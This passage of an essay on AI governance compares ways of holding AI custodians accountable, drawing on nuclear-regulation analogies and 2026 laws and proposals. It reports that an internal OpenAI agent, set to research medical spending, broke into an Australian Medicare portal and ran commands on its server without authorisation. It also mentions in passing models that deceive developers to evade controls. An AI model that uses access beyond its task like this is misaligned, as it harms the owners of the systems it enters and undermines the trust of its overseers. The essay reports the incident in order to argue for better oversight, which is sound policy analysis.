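Bostrom's own proposal is closer to what already exists. Companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world would buy shares in them, and the host country's government would regulate them. Either the company or the government could block a model's release. This is an advantage over a national project if the two judge the danger separately. If the government relied on the company's tests, or wanted the model for its army, its veto would add much less protection.

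Bostrom argues that this would spread influence more widely than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, and at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. But these figures assume that shareholders have influence in proportion to the shares they own. In his own illustration, some shares have one vote and others have 1,000. Anthropic's public investors, for example, cannot normally outvote its founders.

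Foreign shareholders would also have little protection against the host government. *The Moonshot* (2026), a commentary on AI policy, reports that the American government used export controls in June to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, because of domestic concerns about cybersecurity. America's allies lost access as a side effect. On this account, a host government can stop a company's model within days. This is reassuring if the model is dangerous, but it could also cut off a hospital abroad that depends on the model, and owning shares would not help the hospital regain access.

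Bostrom suggests protecting investors' property by giving other countries cryptographic keys, which they could use to resist if the host government tried to seize the company. Data centres would keep running only while they received signed messages from enough countries. If nine countries had keys and the centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the centres. A similar mechanism could stop a dangerous model, although waiting for six governments to agree might take too long.

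Letting any one country stop the computers would be faster but would produce more false alarms. If nine countries each had a 5% chance of mistakenly stopping them in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 37%. Still, the others could restart the computers after a mistaken shutdown, while nobody could recall weights after a mistaken release. It would therefore be reasonable to let two or three countries stop a model, but to require six to agree before its weights are released.

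## What accountability does each kind of custodian need?

A government or committee can use a veto over a release well only if somebody reports the danger in time. In Bovens's terms, accountability requires a custodian to inform a forum, answer its questions and face consequences. Companies often fail to inform the forum because they control the information. States can also control the forum, by inspecting themselves or keeping others out with secrecy laws. A community may have nobody who can answer a technical question, and may have no duty to answer outsiders.

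### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file.

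OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But the public did not learn of the incident for more than three months. The dates below are in Australian time, and most come from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

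| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
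| 15 September | They confirm that the site has the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in. The government's systems had missed it too, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send a warning, and the government took another nine to pass it from a public inbox to the people in charge.

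Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce. The Turkish report *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, in Dünya, adds that officials were considering referring the case to the police. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected site. Of these steps, only a police referral could have led directly to a penalty for OpenAI. The government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it may introduce in 2027.

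### Getting information out of a company

A reporting deadline would have shortened only some of these delays. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework for AI law that would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the break-in. It could even discourage companies from searching their records, since they would have to report only the incidents they found. Companies therefore also need a duty to search for incidents.

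An auditor can check whether a company is searching its records of agent runs properly for break-ins, but reading a random sample would rarely be enough. If one run in 10,000 contains a break-in, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. A company with billions of runs has to search them mostly with software, which the auditor could test by secretly adding 100 fake break-ins to the records and counting how many the company finds.

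Auditors also need a reason to report bad news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories began to pollute less.

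Anthropic's June framework includes a similar idea. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing a lenient one. The Gujarat result is encouraging, but it may apply only partly to AI, because two honest evaluators may disagree about what a model can do, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney again.

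Embedded evaluators can notice problems earlier than auditors because they are on site while managers make decisions. One of them might have asked about the alerts that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at nuclear power plants for decades, and it stations at least two at every plant. They can go almost anywhere without notice. The regulator pays them and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator invited by a company is in a weaker position if the company can end the visit or decide what the evaluator may tell others. METR acknowledged that worry about future invitations had affected how it wrote its report on OpenAI.

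Near misses need gentler treatment, or people will hide them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, so the regulator learns about dangers that pilots might never report to it directly. The same method would protect AI companies less well, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one a report described.

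If managers decide to hide a danger, the public may learn about it only from an employee. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company. California now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to let them report anonymously within the company.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade people with a lot of money at stake to report wrongdoing. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. California's AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a reward at the same rate would be at most $300,000 per violation. Many AI researchers could lose far more if reporting damaged their employer or their career.

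### Inspection by rivals

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because a bad accident at one company's plant could turn the public against them all. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some work for INPO and others are on loan from other companies, so a supervisor from one plant may watch the night shift at another. They observe repairs and training exercises, question staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They then report to the company's managers, who have to explain how they will fix the problems.

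INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. This embarrasses those whose plants did badly in front of the people whose opinion they probably value most. A poor grade can also raise a plant's premiums at the industry's mutual insurer.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure from INPO can help to change a company's leaders, but that INPO needs a regulator with the power to close plants. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter blaming the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

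Two layers of inspection can also miss the same fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the resident inspectors had discovered it.

AI companies have some of the same reasons to inspect one another, because a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. A rival's engineers would also understand what they saw better than most officials would. But when American nuclear companies founded INPO, they mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had few commercial secrets to protect from each other. OpenAI would be reluctant to let an Anthropic engineer watch it train a model. Inspectors could concentrate on security, monitoring and how staff respond to alerts, and stay out of the design work. Those three areas would have covered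 most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

### A shared bill for accidents

Nuclear companies also have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, the owner of each large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments of about $25 million. Together, the insurance and the contributions for around 95 reactors can provide up to roughly $16 billion.

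The companies' liability is capped, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for losses above the cap. In return, the companies give up most of their legal defences in a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. The same rule would help victims of an AI disaster, because a court may have no standard of proper care to apply.

Owners contribute the same amount for each reactor, wherever the accident happened. The reactor that caused it would therefore account for only about 1% of the shared contributions, although its owner would also lose the reactor. Sharing the cost weakens that owner's reason to be careful but gives every other owner a reason to want the reactor inspected, so the insurance pool and INPO work better together than either would alone.

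The cap is harder to defend. Congress introduced it because companies would not build reactors if a single accident could ruin them, so it in effect subsidizes a dangerous activity. It may also be much too low, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has cost several times $16 billion.

Suppose six AI companies each had to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster at any one of them. If one company caused $500 billion in damage, victims would receive $60 billion from the pool. With a 1% annual chance of disaster at each company, each would expect to pay about $500 million a year for disasters at the other five, which would justify spending a good deal on inspectors. The pool should charge careless companies more, based on their grades.

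AI companies could have such a pool without a cap. A company worth over $1 trillion can afford much more than $10 billion, and capping its payments there would bring back the problem Shavell described, in which an owner ignores harm it will never have to pay for. Amodei would also keep ordinary liability for companies even if they have followed every safety rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. This matters because the rules for a poorly understood technology are likely to have gaps.

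Private insurers would struggle to set fair premiums because they have no history of AI catastrophes to base them on. They could still require basic precautions, such as complete logs and limits on who can copy the weights.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, order a company to reduce a danger, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their frontier models. These state laws rely more on disclosure than on letting officials stop a release.

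| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
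| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the European fine could reach $1.5 billion. California's would be $1 million, or 0.002% of sales. A fine that small may still matter if customers and investors notice it, but it would not outweigh the profit from a popular model.

The Medicare break-in might have fallen outside all these laws. California's reporting rule mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, or in which a catastrophic danger becomes real. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European rules mainly cover models put on the market, and this agent was working inside OpenAI. New York's law was not yet in force.

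American federal law adds little accountability. In June 2026 President Trump created a process that lets developers share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as voluntary.

### Promises, charters and waiting periods

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. InfoCom reported that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

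The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, is at the other extreme. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling such a system would need a charter from the department, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

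A company that broke the ban or evaded the pause could face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would threaten even a company that could easily afford a fine.

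However, the ban's definition is open to dispute. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already do, while a company could point to the many tasks they still do badly. Whether someone goes to prison could depend on which argument a court accepts.

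The bill is also unlikely to pass soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though some employees of leading AI companies supported it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders plans to revive it in the new Congress in January.

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal that falls between the accord and the ban. Amodei wants a law with five elements:

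- Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models unless their safety measures had kept up.

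In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If AI became so good at research that each model could build a better one in a day, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would allow about 24.

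The wait limits the number of steps but not their size. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei's fifth element could stop a step that was too large if officials could tell in advance how capable the next model would be.

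OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more powerful systems. Anews reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. That could be hard to meet, since OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

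OpenAI suggests comparing models by their perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is harder to fake than many tests, because a model that predicts badly on purpose also becomes less useful. But extra training on hacking tasks could make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity.

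The Italian newspaper La Notizia points out that OpenAI's document does not propose a new law or compulsory government checks. The table compares what would happen under each arrangement when a company and its critics disagree about a model.

| | Who judges whether the model is safe? | Who can stop it? | What if the company goes ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, with an outside auditor | The company | Bad publicity |
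| Sanders–Casar bill | A federal department | The department | Dissolution, and possibly prison |
| Amodei's proposal | Public agencies or licensed testers | The government | Whatever penalties Congress sets |
| OpenAI's proposal | Developers, using shared measures | Developers | Pressure from the other developers |

A practical advantage of OpenAI's plan is that companies could start without waiting for Congress. However, American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would probably want a legal exemption. Even this voluntary plan may therefore need the government's help.

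### Who should write the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences its regulation so much that the rules serve the industry. Critics suspect Anthropic of this because of a confidential bill it drafted, which became public in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

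The figures in Anthropic's draft bill are less suspicious than they look, because California's law had already used them to define a catastrophic risk. The burden of proof is a bigger problem. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, writes that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, and that the danger would have to be imminent. The government could rarely prove imminent danger from a technology nobody fully understands. If the company had to prove that its model was safe, this lack of understanding would count against the release instead.

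*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay. But he noted that the October draft, which would also have overridden some state laws, was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws in practice.

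Anthropic's defenders can reply that the November proposal goes against the company's commercial interests in several ways. It would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, keep companies liable for damage and delay their use of their own best models. Officials also need help from people who know how models work, most of whom work in the industry.

These are good reasons to consult AI companies, but not to let them choose who decides. Bullock suggests that someone else write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it in public. Until then, the October draft is better evidence of how the company lobbies than an essay by its chief executive.

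Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, raise a different objection. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". An honest regulator could respond by refusing approval whenever the tests are inconclusive. With present methods, that might mean refusing most new frontier models, which would be close to a pause.

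### When a state inspects itself

A state that runs a model can appoint the inspectors, classify what they find and refuse to fine itself. Oversight of American nuclear weapons plants offers some ways to correct this. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's weapons plants, including Hanford. The board can inspect the plants and normally publishes its recommendations. The energy secretary must accept or reject each one in writing, usually within 45 days.

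The board cannot close a plant or impose a fine, so it relies mainly on publicity. Another level of government may be able to do more. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution violations at a uranium plant. Within months Congress changed the law on hazardous waste so that states could fine federal facilities. A similar rule could let California fine a federal AI laboratory, which would help with the problem Konisky and Teodoro found, a reluctance to punish public agencies.

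Europe's AI Act leaves large gaps in the oversight of public custodians. It exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and lets each member country decide to what extent it can fine its own public bodies. The most dangerous publicly controlled models could therefore have the weakest outside supervision.

Legislators need security clearance and their own technical staff to question a secret programme. They also need to want answers, and the committee that supervised the Atomic Energy Commission often did not. Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from within and report to Congress, can help legislators. But their independence depends on the president choosing not to dismiss them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

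Disclosure laws limit secrecy, but often only after a long time. Many historically valuable American secrets become public automatically after 25 years, but secrets about making nuclear weapons are exempt. A better law for AI would treat information about hazards separately from information about capabilities, much as ACHRE did for the Green Run. An agency could keep secret how its model breaks into computers, but would have to warn the owners of any system the model had damaged.

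Suppose an American government laboratory, instead of OpenAI, had run the agent that entered the Medicare portal. If the laboratory had noticed, officials would have had to tell Australia, an ally, that their agent had broken into its computers. They might have classified the report for fear that Australia would see the break-in as spying. Since Australia's own systems had missed the break-in, the public might never have heard of it. An independent inspector with the right to read the laboratory's logs and notify the victim could have prevented that.

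Legislative oversight can uncover more about an incident once people know it has happened. In Australia, Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents on the break-in and obtained almost 100 pages, which revealed the government's nine-day delay as well as OpenAI's. But the release came two months after Albanese's announcement, and she could hardly have requested the documents without knowing about the incident.

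### When a community needs outsiders

A community can usually get expert help if somebody else pays for it. Residents near one of America's worst toxic waste sites can apply for a federal grant, initially up to $50,000, to hire an independent technical adviser. The adviser explains official studies and can point out anything they missed. The villagers of Old Massett would have benefited from an adviser before they voted on adding iron to the ocean, because they relied on information from people who wanted the project approved. The same sum would pay for little testing of a frontier AI model, so communities would need to share evaluators.

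Expert advice would not give outsiders a say in a community's decisions. Between countries, the Espoo Convention, a treaty signed in 1991, requires a government planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border to notify the affected country and let the public there comment on equal terms with its own. A community that holds a powerful model could likewise give notice before a major change and reserve seats on its board for people outside it. A right to comment would not let outsiders block a change, though, and members might hear their objections and still vote for their own interests.

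Communities need limits that they cannot vote away. Cambridge accepted the national safety guidelines for DNA research as a minimum and added rules of its own, so residents could demand more caution but not less. These limits have to apply before the dangerous step. Governments responded to the Haida project only after the iron was in the ocean, and they would be just as late if they objected after a community had published a model's weights.

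Compulsory insurance could force volunteers to stop, because someone like Lasse Collin cannot afford to insure millions of servers. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, are more sensible. They exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds the software into its own product can be liable for the software's defects. That company profits from the software and can pay to have it checked.

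If a cooperative had run the Medicare agent on its members' computers, the person who asked about medical spending might have seen in the agent's record that it had forced its way into the portal, and the incident could have come to light within hours. But that person might have read only the answer, and nobody else would have had the record. A member who did notice might have posted the discovery online, which would have informed the public quickly but also shown criminals how to get in before Services Australia could repair the portal.

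A federation of such cooperatives could require members to keep logs and report break-ins to a single security team. The team could warn the victim privately and tell the public once the site was safe. The federation would have no authority over people who had downloaded the same model but never joined.
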